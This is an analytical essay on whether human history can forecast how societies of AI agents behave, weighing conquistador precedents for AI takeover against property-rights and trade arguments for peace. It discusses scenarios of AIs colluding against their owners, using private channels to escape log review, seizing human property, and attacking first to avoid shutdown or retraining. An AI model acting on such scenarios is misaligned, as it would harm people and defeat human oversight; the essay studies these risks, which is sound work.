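# Whether human history can predict how societies of AI agents will behave

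## What it means to use history as a reference class

People who forecast how large numbers of AI agents will treat one another have very few past cases to go on, so many argue from human history. Companies already run agents that write software, answer customers and buy things. Suppose that in a few years millions of agents bargain and compete with one another on behalf of different people and firms. One forecaster expects the strongest agents to seize whatever the weaker ones control, as the conquistadors did in Mexico and Peru. Another expects peace, because people who hold property under a common law mostly leave their neighbours' property alone. Both use human groups to predict how non-human groups will behave, and it is not obvious that either is justified in doing so.

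A model is a trained AI system, stored as a file of numerical weights that a computer can run many times at once. An agent is one running instance of a model, with its own task, memory and tools. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for. A society of AI agents is a group of many agents that interact repeatedly and affect one another's success, whether they run one model or several. A thousand agents, each with a different owner, may therefore all run the same model, which has no close parallel among people.

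Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers with posts at Google, use human history to predict how AI agents will develop. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they expect hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, such as language, writing and law, and that the next will too. Human societies keep order through courts, markets and bureaucracies more than through individual virtue, so the researchers want digital equivalents for agents. They do not discuss conquest, which is also a large part of how human societies have dealt with one another.

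### One case, two base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequencies or patterns a forecaster uses to predict a new case. The base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a certain way. The difficulty is that any case belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ.

In an example with invented numbers, the Victorian logician John Venn supposed that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. His chance of benefiting is 10% based on his nationality and 90% based on his illness, and both statistics are correct.

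The two figures don't justify taking a value between them either. Suppose 10,000 Englishmen went to Madeira, 100 of them consumptive, along with 900 consumptives from other countries. The figures then imply that 9,000 of the Englishmen suffered and 900 of the 1,000 consumptives benefited. Those totals are possible if all 100 English consumptives suffered and every foreign one benefited, but also if all 100 English consumptives benefited and 100 of the foreign ones suffered. The two base rates are therefore consistent with any value from zero to one for Smith's chance of benefiting.

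Venn thought that someone who had to choose would class Smith as a consumptive, since the state of his lungs has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. That is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of causes that neither table contains. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule does not settle Smith's case, because neither Englishmen nor consumptives are a subset of the other. Narrowing a class also leaves fewer cases to learn from. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting, starts with the lifespan of dictators, narrows to dictators of small countries, and ends with dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Qaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, a class whose only member is the man whose future is in question.

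Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the problem arise for the other main accounts of probability as well as for the one that defines probability as frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools reduce the problem for someone making a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Predicting the future of AI societies is much closer to an individual case, because nobody has thousands of earlier AI societies to check a method against.

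### The outside view and how it stalls

A forecaster can work from the details of the case at hand, which psychologists call the inside view, or set those details aside and ask how similar cases turned out, which they call the outside view. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to see their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman had done so himself. In 1976 he was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgment, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague who knew of comparable projects how those had gone. About 40% of those teams had given up, and the colleague could recall none that had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took about eight more years to finish.

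The outside view worked there because nobody disputed the class. The colleague could think of no advantage the team had over the others. With AI, people dispute the class itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, said on a mailing list that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that useful comparisons need no such strict similarity. He proposed taking all predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as the class and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky answered in the same thread that if a class is not immediately obvious, one cannot make one up and call the result an outside view.

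Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) uses the name "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side puts forward its own reference class. It describes three people doing this with the arrival of self-improving AI. One commentator classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true. Hanson put it in a series with animal brains, early humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky suggested the origin of life and the start of human design, which would imply that forecasts of business as usual greatly underestimate the change. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only weak, vague predictions. Hanson objected, with some justification, that he had argued the matter at length on other grounds and was not trying to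 close the discussion.

In the comments below the essay, one participant held that past contacts between peoples are the obvious guide to a future contact with aliens. Another said those contacts had grown more peaceful as technology advanced, and asked why one should not extend that trend and predict extremely peaceful aliens. So even people who agree on the events can disagree on the forecast, depending on whether they average the past cases or extend a trend.

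Discussion may do little to resolve disagreements about which history to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project that brought together 22 people, half of them sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and half concerned that it would. They were debating the danger to humanity, not relations among agents, but the dispute was similar. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median estimate had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the project's arguments. The groups understood each other and could summarise each other's case well. But they started from different histories, the sceptics from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many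 large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The choice of history was probably only part of why they still disagreed, because the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and the groups also differed over how far to trust long theoretical arguments.

### Three things history can be evidence for

Some of these disputes are confused because the two sides use history for different purposes. One use is to estimate a base rate. If most encounters of a certain kind ended in plunder, this one probably will too. Another is to show that something can happen, which takes only a single precedent. A third is to provide evidence for a mechanism, a cause that produced some regularity and may produce it again. A disanalogy, meaning a difference between two cases that may stop a conclusion from carrying over, weakens these three uses to different degrees.

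Base rates are the easiest kind of historical evidence to undermine. Yudkowsky compares a sound outside view to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. The new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. Any difference that might change the frequency is a problem, even if nobody can tell in which direction. An AI agent that its owner can copy overnight differs from every person or group in the historical record. That record is also short, and the people who compile it usually know how each episode ended.

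A precedent is harder to refute because it supports a weaker claim, that a conclusion deserves serious consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes arguments of this kind from those that give a conclusion some degree of probability. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noticed that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself, just as a hollow shell of matter exerts no gravity there. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of distance. The likeness gave physicists a reason to investigate the idea but did not establish how probable it was. A precedent can therefore be rare or lucky and still be useful, but it fails if the event depended on something the new case lacks. For example, if a small force won only because it found local allies, its victory is no precedent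 for a setting where it could find none.

For mechanisms, the most useful distinction is the philosopher Mary Hesse's between horizontal and vertical relations. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets may be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Hesse calls such resemblances between the two sides of an analogy horizontal relations. Vertical relations hold within one side, for instance between the Earth's having a moon and its supporting life. A long list of resemblances is worth little if the shared features have nothing to do with the result. Hesse therefore requires the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejects an analogy once someone shows that the new case lacks a property essential to the original. By her standard, physicists' long-held picture of heat as a fluid became unacceptable when they found that heat is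 not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher of analogy, proposes a looser version of this idea. He asks for a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the predicted one, and for some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case. A "critical disanalogy" is a difference that rules this out, and which differences are critical depends on the argument. So a critic who objects that "AI agents are nothing like people" still has to say which connection fails to hold for AI agents.

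Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Benjamin Franklin, who predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning. He had a list of twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, but he knew of no cause linking them to the attraction. By the same reasoning, a pattern that held across very many human societies would deserve some weight even if nobody could explain it. But Franklin could test his prediction by putting up a rod, and he had no long list of known differences between lightning and laboratory electricity. A forecaster who cannot say why a pattern held among humans has no way to tell whether a difference such as AI agents' ability to be copied would disrupt it.

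Analogies can be held to a looser standard outside forecasting. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, holds that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That standard is reasonable for a legislator choosing how to frame a bill, but not for a forecaster, whose prediction about what agents will do can turn out false.

### The test, and five differences

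We can test a historical argument about AI agents by identifying the pattern it relies on, identifying what caused that pattern among humans, and checking whether the same cause is present among the agents.

Evans and colleagues offer the courtroom as a pattern for agent institutions. Courts keep settling disputes although the people in them change, which they attribute to "judge", "attorney" and "jury" being well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Agents can also fill roles, so the comparison holds in that respect. But a human court also relies on the judge and the lawyers being different people, who are unlikely to share every blind spot. If one model plays all the parts, that difference may be missing. Evans and colleagues partly address this problem by calling for AI systems with distinct values to check one another, though giving the same model separate instructions may not be enough.

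A missing cause does not prove the opposite outcome. If whatever kept humans peaceful is absent among agents, the historical case stops being evidence, but something else may still keep the agents peaceful. A cause can also be present while something else counteracts it. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which has led scientists to wonder whether simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was probably a better place for life then because cold hinders life.

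Critics of the human comparison mostly point to five features of AI agents:

- An owner can copy an agent, along with what it has learned, as many times as the available hardware will run.
- Two AIs might merge, replacing themselves with one successor that pursues a compromise between their goals.
- An agent may be able to read another agent's code before deciding whether to deal with it.
- An agent need not die, because its owner can store its files and start it again later.
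- Many agents come from the same training, so they may decide alike without any agreement between them.

Copying is already ordinary. Evans and colleagues describe agents that start copies of themselves, hand out subtasks and recombine the results. Merging by compromise is still a proposal. None of the five is a reason to reject history altogether. If people keep the peace because they fear death, that reason is absent for agents that don't face death. But agents that compete for scarce computing power may well fight, however long they last, if people fight because land is scarce.

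## The Iberian conquests as a precedent

In the early sixteenth century a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas, and a Portuguese force of about a thousand seized some of the richest ports in Asia. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued from these conquests that a fairly small AI might take over the world without godlike technology. Most of the essay concerns a single AI's bid for power, but one part bears on populations of agents. The conquerors were rivals who sometimes fought one another in the middle of a conquest, and they still won. If agents could do the same, competition among them would do little to protect their owners.

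### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men by Kokotajlo's count. Lakeman's essay *Conquest of the Incas*, which draws on Kim MacQuarrie's history of the fall of Peru and the memoir of Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, gives the figure as 400. The Aztec empire had about six million inhabitants. Cortés entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a force about twice as large to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. The capital rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses and recovered in Tlaxcala. Tlaxcala was an independent state, long at war with the Aztecs, that had allied with Cortés in 1519,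 though Kokotajlo mistakenly describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling. In May 1521 Cortés attacked the capital again with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. It fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro reached Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback. The Inca empire had perhaps ten million inhabitants and was coming out of a four-year civil war between two brothers. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months before killing him. He then allied with some Inca generals, took the capital, Cusco, and installed a puppet ruler, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cusco. The Spaniards did not finish the conquest until 1572.

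Afonso de Albuquerque had a narrower aim. In 1506 he and the Portuguese king planned to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out of its trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo says he completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success, because that year he attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and failed to take it.

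Kokotajlo concludes from these stories that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even though it has a tiny share of the world's resources, its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its enemies', it knows little about the region when it arrives, and it is disunited.

### Rivals who agreed on the prize

The Iberian conquerors did fight among themselves. In Peru, the conflict began when Pizarro went to Spain for a royal licence while his business partner, Diego de Almagro, organised the ships and supplies. According to Lakeman, the contract Pizarro brought back made him governor of Peru and Almagro mayor of Tumbes, a single coastal town. Within a few years the two were at war. Pizarro's side executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541. Afonso fought renegade Portuguese, took Malacca against a rival's orders and lost his post because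 of intrigues at home.

Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited these quarrels and prevailed by allying with one group of invaders against another. He answers that superior cunning was part of the reason, and that the conquistadors were presumably united "in the ways that mattered". This answer mostly restates the puzzle. Local rulers did try to use the invaders' divisions. Díaz reports that Moctezuma exchanged messages with Narváez, who promised to free him. In 1537 Almagro negotiated with Manco, and when the talks failed he crowned Manco's half-brother Paullu, who backed him against the Pizarros and later joined them.

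No local ruler could find a Spanish faction prepared to give the country back. Almagro wanted Cusco for himself, and an Inca who helped him get it would still have had a Spanish governor. The Spaniards were fighting over which of them would rule, so the Incas would lose whichever side won. This explains the pattern better than cunning does, and it doesn't require any agreement between the rivals.

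The allies generally did badly, though not uniformly. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards broke their treaties with the peoples who had helped them and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala, the most important of those allies, lost its independence but kept its own government and some privileges under the Spanish crown.

### "Different users and owners"

Kokotajlo had already applied this history to groups of AIs. In 2019 Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI, argued that AIs may coordinate far more easily than people can, for instance by merging. Kokotajlo offered historical parallels in a comment under Dai's post, and in 2022 he quoted his comment in *Linkpost*, a discussion of an essay by Robin Hanson.

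The comment describes a series of losers who fail to understand how the winners act together. A tiger cannot see why a whole band of hunters attacks it over one dead child. Hunter-gatherers who raid a village are amazed when thousands of farmers pay for a professional army to punish them. The peoples whom Europe colonised saw Europeans constantly fighting one another but dividing up whole continents more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagines a Native American who advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power, which would have been disastrous. He expects people to be just as surprised when AIs act together despite having "different users and owners" and explicit orders to compete. Even if the AIs were fighting one another, he thinks they would still find a way to leave humans out of any deal they reached.

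Another reader pointed out that none of these groups managed to keep the peace among themselves. Kokotajlo then speculated, with less confidence, that wars between AIs might be mild, with the losing side giving up early and keeping some influence.

By 2022 he had added an argument that does not depend on history. Suppose several AI factions and humanity could all form coalitions with one another. The AIs could side with humans against one AI faction, but someone would then have to be the next victim, and humans would become less useful as allies as AIs gained power relative to them. He also thought it plausible that rival AI factions would never form, because the AIs might all be copies of one model or products of similar training.

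In a reply in the same thread, a commenter who appears to be Hanson accepted that AIs would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had compared humans' position to that of horses. The commenter answered that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island with ancient Greek technology and cliffs that no army can climb. After 1500 the islanders let Europeans in, on the islanders' terms, as slaves, servants and craftsmen. The island's laws forbid the natives to learn any foreign language or to understand how European devices work, which represents humans' inability to keep up with AI research. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the natives a hundred to one and run the economy. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that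 the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

The story does show that people who start as servants may not remain servants. But these servants are Europeans, with languages their masters can't learn and a homeland outside the island. They have a common identity before they enter anyone's household. The story assumes that agents with different owners would have something similar, which is the point in dispute.

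### Disease, steel and allies

Readers' most common objection concerned disease. Matthew Barnett, who also writes on AI forecasting, argued in 2020 that Old World epidemics were the main reason the American empires fell, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He noted that Africans had already been exposed to Old World diseases, and that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies were no better armed than the Aztecs or Incas.

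Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had made much of his progress before it mattered. The dates support the second point. Smallpox came to Mexico with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, when he already held the emperor, and it killed his native allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo also argued that if Cortés beat a society 10,000 times the size of his force, an epidemic that killed nine-tenths of it would still have left him outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses.

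The death toll in Peru is uncertain. Barnett cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Lakeman puts deaths from the first epidemic at around 200,000, or 2% or 3% of the empire's population. The two figures may cover different years, but they are too far apart for an argument to rely heavily on either. The political effect is clearer. Smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and two of his other sons then fought a war against each other.

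Afonso's victories show that an outnumbered force can win without an epidemic. But he held ports from the sea and never tried to rule an inland empire, so his case doesn't establish that Cortés or Pizarro could have won without one. Kokotajlo once limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading several long histories of the conquests.

Kokotajlo may also have underrated the technology. The military historian Bret Devereaux argues that horses, steel or disciplined infantry formations would each probably have given an Old World army a decisive advantage in the Americas, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages 1,500 years earlier. Kokotajlo counters by imagining that Cortés gave all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and went home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. If Devereaux is right, the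 American cases are precedents for a very large military gap and weak evidence about agents that are only slightly better than their competitors.

Local allies matter most to how the conquests should be interpreted. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up at most about 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, and the two sides were broadly similar in size. A coalition of Mesoamerican states, not a force of 500 alone, defeated the Aztec empire of six million people, and a small foreign group inside the coalition ended up in control. Peru was similarly divided. Some 100,000 ethnic Incas governed eight to ten million people, and they had conquered most of that territory in the previous 60 years. Kokotajlo counts the alliances as a product of Spanish diplomacy, which certainly took skill. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for wanting Tenochtitlan destroyed, and even skilled diplomats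 would not have found allies in a country without such quarrels.

### Which of these causes agents would share

The men under Cortés and Narváez shared a king and a church before their commanders quarrelled, and many had passed through the same Caribbean settlements. Narváez's defeated soldiers could therefore join Cortés almost at once without giving up their earlier allegiance. Agents that work for rival firms have no such earlier bond by default, since each works for a particular firm from the start. Agents that run the same model are an exception, because their common training might give them common leanings. Whether it does has to be established by testing agents, since the conquistadors are no evidence for it.

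Language helped the Spaniards too. They could bargain among themselves directly, while Moctezuma and Atahualpa depended on a handful of interpreters to understand them, most of whom served the Spaniards. Agents can also talk to one another easily, but mainly in languages their owners can read. An owner who keeps the logs can therefore read most of their messages without an interpreter, which Moctezuma could not do with the Spaniards. Owners would lose this advantage if agents found private channels or wrote far more than anyone could check.

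The Spanish crown could punish disobedience and, more importantly, make a conquest legal. Pizarro wanted a royal licence before he sailed, and Cortés needed a pardon afterwards. Agents are also subject to authorities that can punish them, such as their owners, the companies that run the models, and the courts. But the crown was outside the conquered societies and profited from approving conquests because it took a fifth of the treasure, whereas the authorities over agents belong to the society that would be robbed. The crown was also a weak peacekeeper, as the deaths of Almagro and Pizarro show, so its authority probably explains who kept the gains better than it explains who won.

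Each of Pizarro's soldiers stood to gain from plunder. Lakeman describes them as adventurers who had been promised shares according to rank and equipment, and many had bought their weapons on credit. If AI agents only pursue their owners' tasks, they have no such stake, and agents with different owners are closer to hired soldiers whose pay goes to someone else. The precedent therefore depends on Kokotajlo's assumption that AIs will want things that differ systematically from what people want.

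If agents have aims of their own, they may not need a common past to cooperate. Kokotajlo mentions the Boxer Rebellion, a Chinese uprising against foreigners that eight powers joined forces to suppress in 1900. Japan was one of them, though it shared no language or religion with the others and American warships had forced it open less than fifty years before. Each power expected to gain more by joining than by helping China. Rival agents could reason the same way, provided they could keep what they took.

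Division among the losing side is the cause that carries over best to AI agents. Human owners are rivals, as the peoples of Mexico were, and some would gladly use a powerful newcomer against a competitor. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, in which the advised side wins and the advisers end up as the real rulers. A firm that gives its agents ever more authority in order to beat another firm would be in roughly Tlaxcala's position. This requires only that the owners are divided and that the agents are useful to them but ultimately have different goals, even if the agents have no bond with one another at the start.

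### The expeditions that failed

The three conquests are therefore more than enough to show that a small party can dispossess a much larger society even while its members fight each other, and that a treaty with one of the rival factions may be worth little to those who sign it. For AI agents, this is possible only if they have aims of their own.

These cases do not show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo expected to be accused of selecting cases that suited his argument. He replied that three conquerors of separate regions, all from one corner of Europe and all within a generation, could hardly be a coincidence, and that dozens of lesser successes followed. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a similar story elsewhere, and found one when he looked. That is a better test than starting with three chosen cases, but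 a search for another conqueror cannot turn up a defeat. The cases are also not independent, since Pizarro used Cortés's campaign as his plan.

Barnett made a general version of this complaint in 2024, arguing that people offer analogies about AI as illustrations and then treat them as arguments, and that they choose the ones that suggest the picture they want. One of his examples compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee that may one day attack its keeper. He asked why the animal should not be a golden retriever. He held that an analogy can support a forecast only if someone looks for all the relevant cases without favouring either side. One commenter replied that analogies are legitimate but weak evidence, and that a good reference class or an actual model of the situation should override them. The commenter added that a reference class is good to the extent that nobody disputes it.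 Another objected that Barnett's own expectation, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, also rests on informal comparison.

Barnett's demand is reasonable here, because a wider search contradicts Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors had few failures. In 1517, two years before Cortés, the Maya of Yucatán drove off Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, who died of his wounds. The Maya had no single emperor to kidnap, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697, which suggests that a society without a central ruler is harder to conquer. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, attempted another conquest in Florida in 1528. He marched inland with about 300 men, and only four of them eventually reached Mexico.

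## Property rights as a precedent for peace

Within a single legal system, strong people mostly leave weak people's property alone, even when they could easily take it. The peoples the Spaniards conquered, by contrast, had never lived under Spanish law. Some forecasters consider respect for property a better precedent for AI agents than conquest, because companies are deploying agents in an economy that already has owners, contracts and courts.

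In a passage from a 2009 blog post, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world. The passage does not explain why robots would apply the same law to humans as to themselves. Wei Dai replied that AIs might instead merge and then have little need for law among themselves.

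### Why nobody robs Alaska

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why the law might be the same. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. He wants AIs with persistent goals to be free to refuse work, earn wages and own things.

Assadi starts by asking why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's non-federal property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of concern for Alaskans, but mostly because robbing Alaska would frighten every other property owner in the country. People who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing, so even robbers whose own property was safe would find less to buy.

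If a coalition of AIs seized everything humans own, each member would have seen its partners rob a weaker group and would have to consider whether it might be next. That risk could deter even an AI that cared nothing for humans. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and spend its wages on paperclips, and it would revolt only if it expected to get more paperclips that way, allowing for the risk. Humans would not have to be useful for this to deter AIs, and in Assadi's scenario they may do no work and live on rents and dividends.

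Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement each party keeps because it expects the others to do so. AIs might settle on a different one. If a single AI became powerful enough to do without everyone else, it could own everything and ignore everyone else's fears. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance to the rapid self-improvement that might produce such an AI. He expects a long period of mixed human and AI work instead, partly because the best models at the time still struggled to shop online. Models have since improved at this.

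AIs with superhuman coordination might also band together and exclude everyone else. Assadi doubts that they would coordinate so well, because even fully rational parties hide information from one another and cannot always bind their future selves. Finally, AIs might respect only the property of other AIs, simply because its owners are AIs. This is the most serious problem for his argument, since it requires neither a single dominant AI nor perfect coordination.

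Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, pressed him on this in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Filan said that Alaskans are much like other Americans and produce things, and that AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi answered by imagining three grades of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. The A-grade AIs still have jobs, but better models will one day replace them, and they will then live on their savings as the humans do. He argued that they would therefore be foolish to help establish a rule that those who produce nothing lose their property.

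A top group that never expected to become obsolete would have less to fear. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages once they saw what had happened to the humans. Filan pointed out that the top group could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of itself on their hardware, whereas people who conquered Alaska could not copy themselves to populate it. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs facing seizure could destroy their hardware. He agreed that nobody knows how well owners would protect the hardware.

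### War Communism and other evidence

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik government's policy from 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took farm produce from peasants, banned private trade and began to abolish money. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%.

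The economic figures roughly match those of historians. Alec Nove's standard economic history of the Soviet Union puts output in 1921 at 21% of its 1913 level in large-scale industry, 31% in industry as a whole and 60% in agriculture. But the fall since 1913 also reflects damage from the First World War and from a civil war that cut the Bolsheviks off from much of their coal and oil. The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison found that the economy did better in the world war than scholars had thought, and correspondingly worse in the civil war. That fits Assadi's dates, though it doesn't separate the effects of the policy from those of the fighting. The best support for his mechanism comes from the villages, where peasants who expected to lose their surplus sowed less. In 1921 Lenin replaced the requisitions with a tax and let peasants sell what remained, and farming recovered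 over the next few years.

However, the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone, including the peasant majority, so nobody had to infer from another group's fate that they might be next. The episode is good evidence that general confiscation ruins an economy, but Assadi needs evidence that robbing one group frightens the others.

The removal of the Cherokees is a closer precedent for Assadi's argument, but it weakens his case. In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up intensive farming and give up the land they no longer needed. The Cherokees adopted modern agriculture and a government on the American model, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American offers and keep fighting. He overstates the contrast between the two presidents.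 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia in 1802 that it would extinguish Native claims to land there, and in 1803 Jefferson wrote privately of letting tribes fall into debt so that they would have to sell their land.

The costs that Assadi lists also came from other tribes, not from white landowners. Georgia gave out Cherokee land by lottery, and the winners did not stop investing for fear that the state would take their farms next. For most of the nineteenth century, the United States kept white citizens' property fairly secure while dispossessing Native peoples, and its economy grew quickly.

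Assadi accepts that British settlers in Tasmania may have gained by taking everything. He gives three reasons: the gap in technology was enormous, the two sides shared no legal system, and there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last point is doubtful. In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the surviving bands to leave for Flinders Island, and the historian Henry Reynolds argues that they went under a negotiated agreement.

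Assadi has better evidence for his claim that conquerors rarely take everything. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948, after independence. In a story he tells in the interview, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the population instead. But the Mongols spared people whose work they could tax. In Assadi's scenario, humans would live on rents and have no work to tax, so this precedent gives no reason to expect that they would be spared.

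### Institutions from trial and error

Matthew Barnett, who has criticised the selective use of analogies about AI, gives a more general reason to expect AIs to respect property. He argues that people developed property rights, contract law and banks by trial and error because these institutions made cooperation easier, and only later came to feel that breaking the rules was wrong. He therefore expects agents that face similar problems to adopt similar solutions, whatever their original motives. He also expects AIs to avoid harming less capable agents because they may one day be less capable themselves, much as people protect the old partly because they expect to become old.

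Hunter-gatherers offer some evidence that strong private property is not a universal human instinct. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described bands in which a successful hunter is virtually obliged to hand over the kill. The others ridicule or shun a hunter who refuses, and sometimes kill him.

Even an institution that people had to learn can depend on instincts. One critic of Barnett replied that nearly everyone wants the approval of people they respect, so most people uphold their society's rules, even when this is somewhat against their own interests, and can keep a small ruthless minority in check. But if 99% of the population were ruthless, most of the police and judges would be too. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on Hanson's proposal, argues that a lack of empathy would make it only somewhat easier to organise a majority against a minority, since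 plotters would still risk exposure and punishment at every step. Developers may also be able to train agents to care about rules for their own sake, in which case the agents would not lack a motive to uphold them.

Trial and error also favours whoever has the power to change the rules. It preserved slavery, a system of property that suited the owners, for thousands of years. Barnett's account gives good reason to expect capable agents to develop stable rules for dealing with one another, but weaker reason to expect those rules to include humans.

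### A game in which trade beats attack

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect peace to come from the benefits of trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humans as one player and AIs as another. Each can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently. Humans' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
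|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attack yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each under peace.

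Salib and Goldstein think current law puts humans and AIs in this game. An AI is its owner's property, and an owner who finds that it has unwanted goals will shut it down or retrain it. The AI therefore has reason to attack first. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5, while an honest buyer gets 3. With a court, the cheat has to pay damages and ends up with 2, so paying for the goods is the better choice. Each honest trade gives both sides 3, and they can keep trading unless one attacks the other. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could gain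 from a successful attack.

This makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The repeated game therefore has two stable outcomes, one with trade and one with war, and each side has to trust the other to choose trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that law would help by giving both sides the same expectations.

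The calculation also treats a trade in the distant future as equal in value to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just increase the number of trades required, but it can change the result completely. Suppose that after each round there is a fixed chance *d* that trade ends for good. The expected total from peaceful trade is then

3 + 3(1 − *d*) + 3(1 − *d*)² + … = 3/*d*

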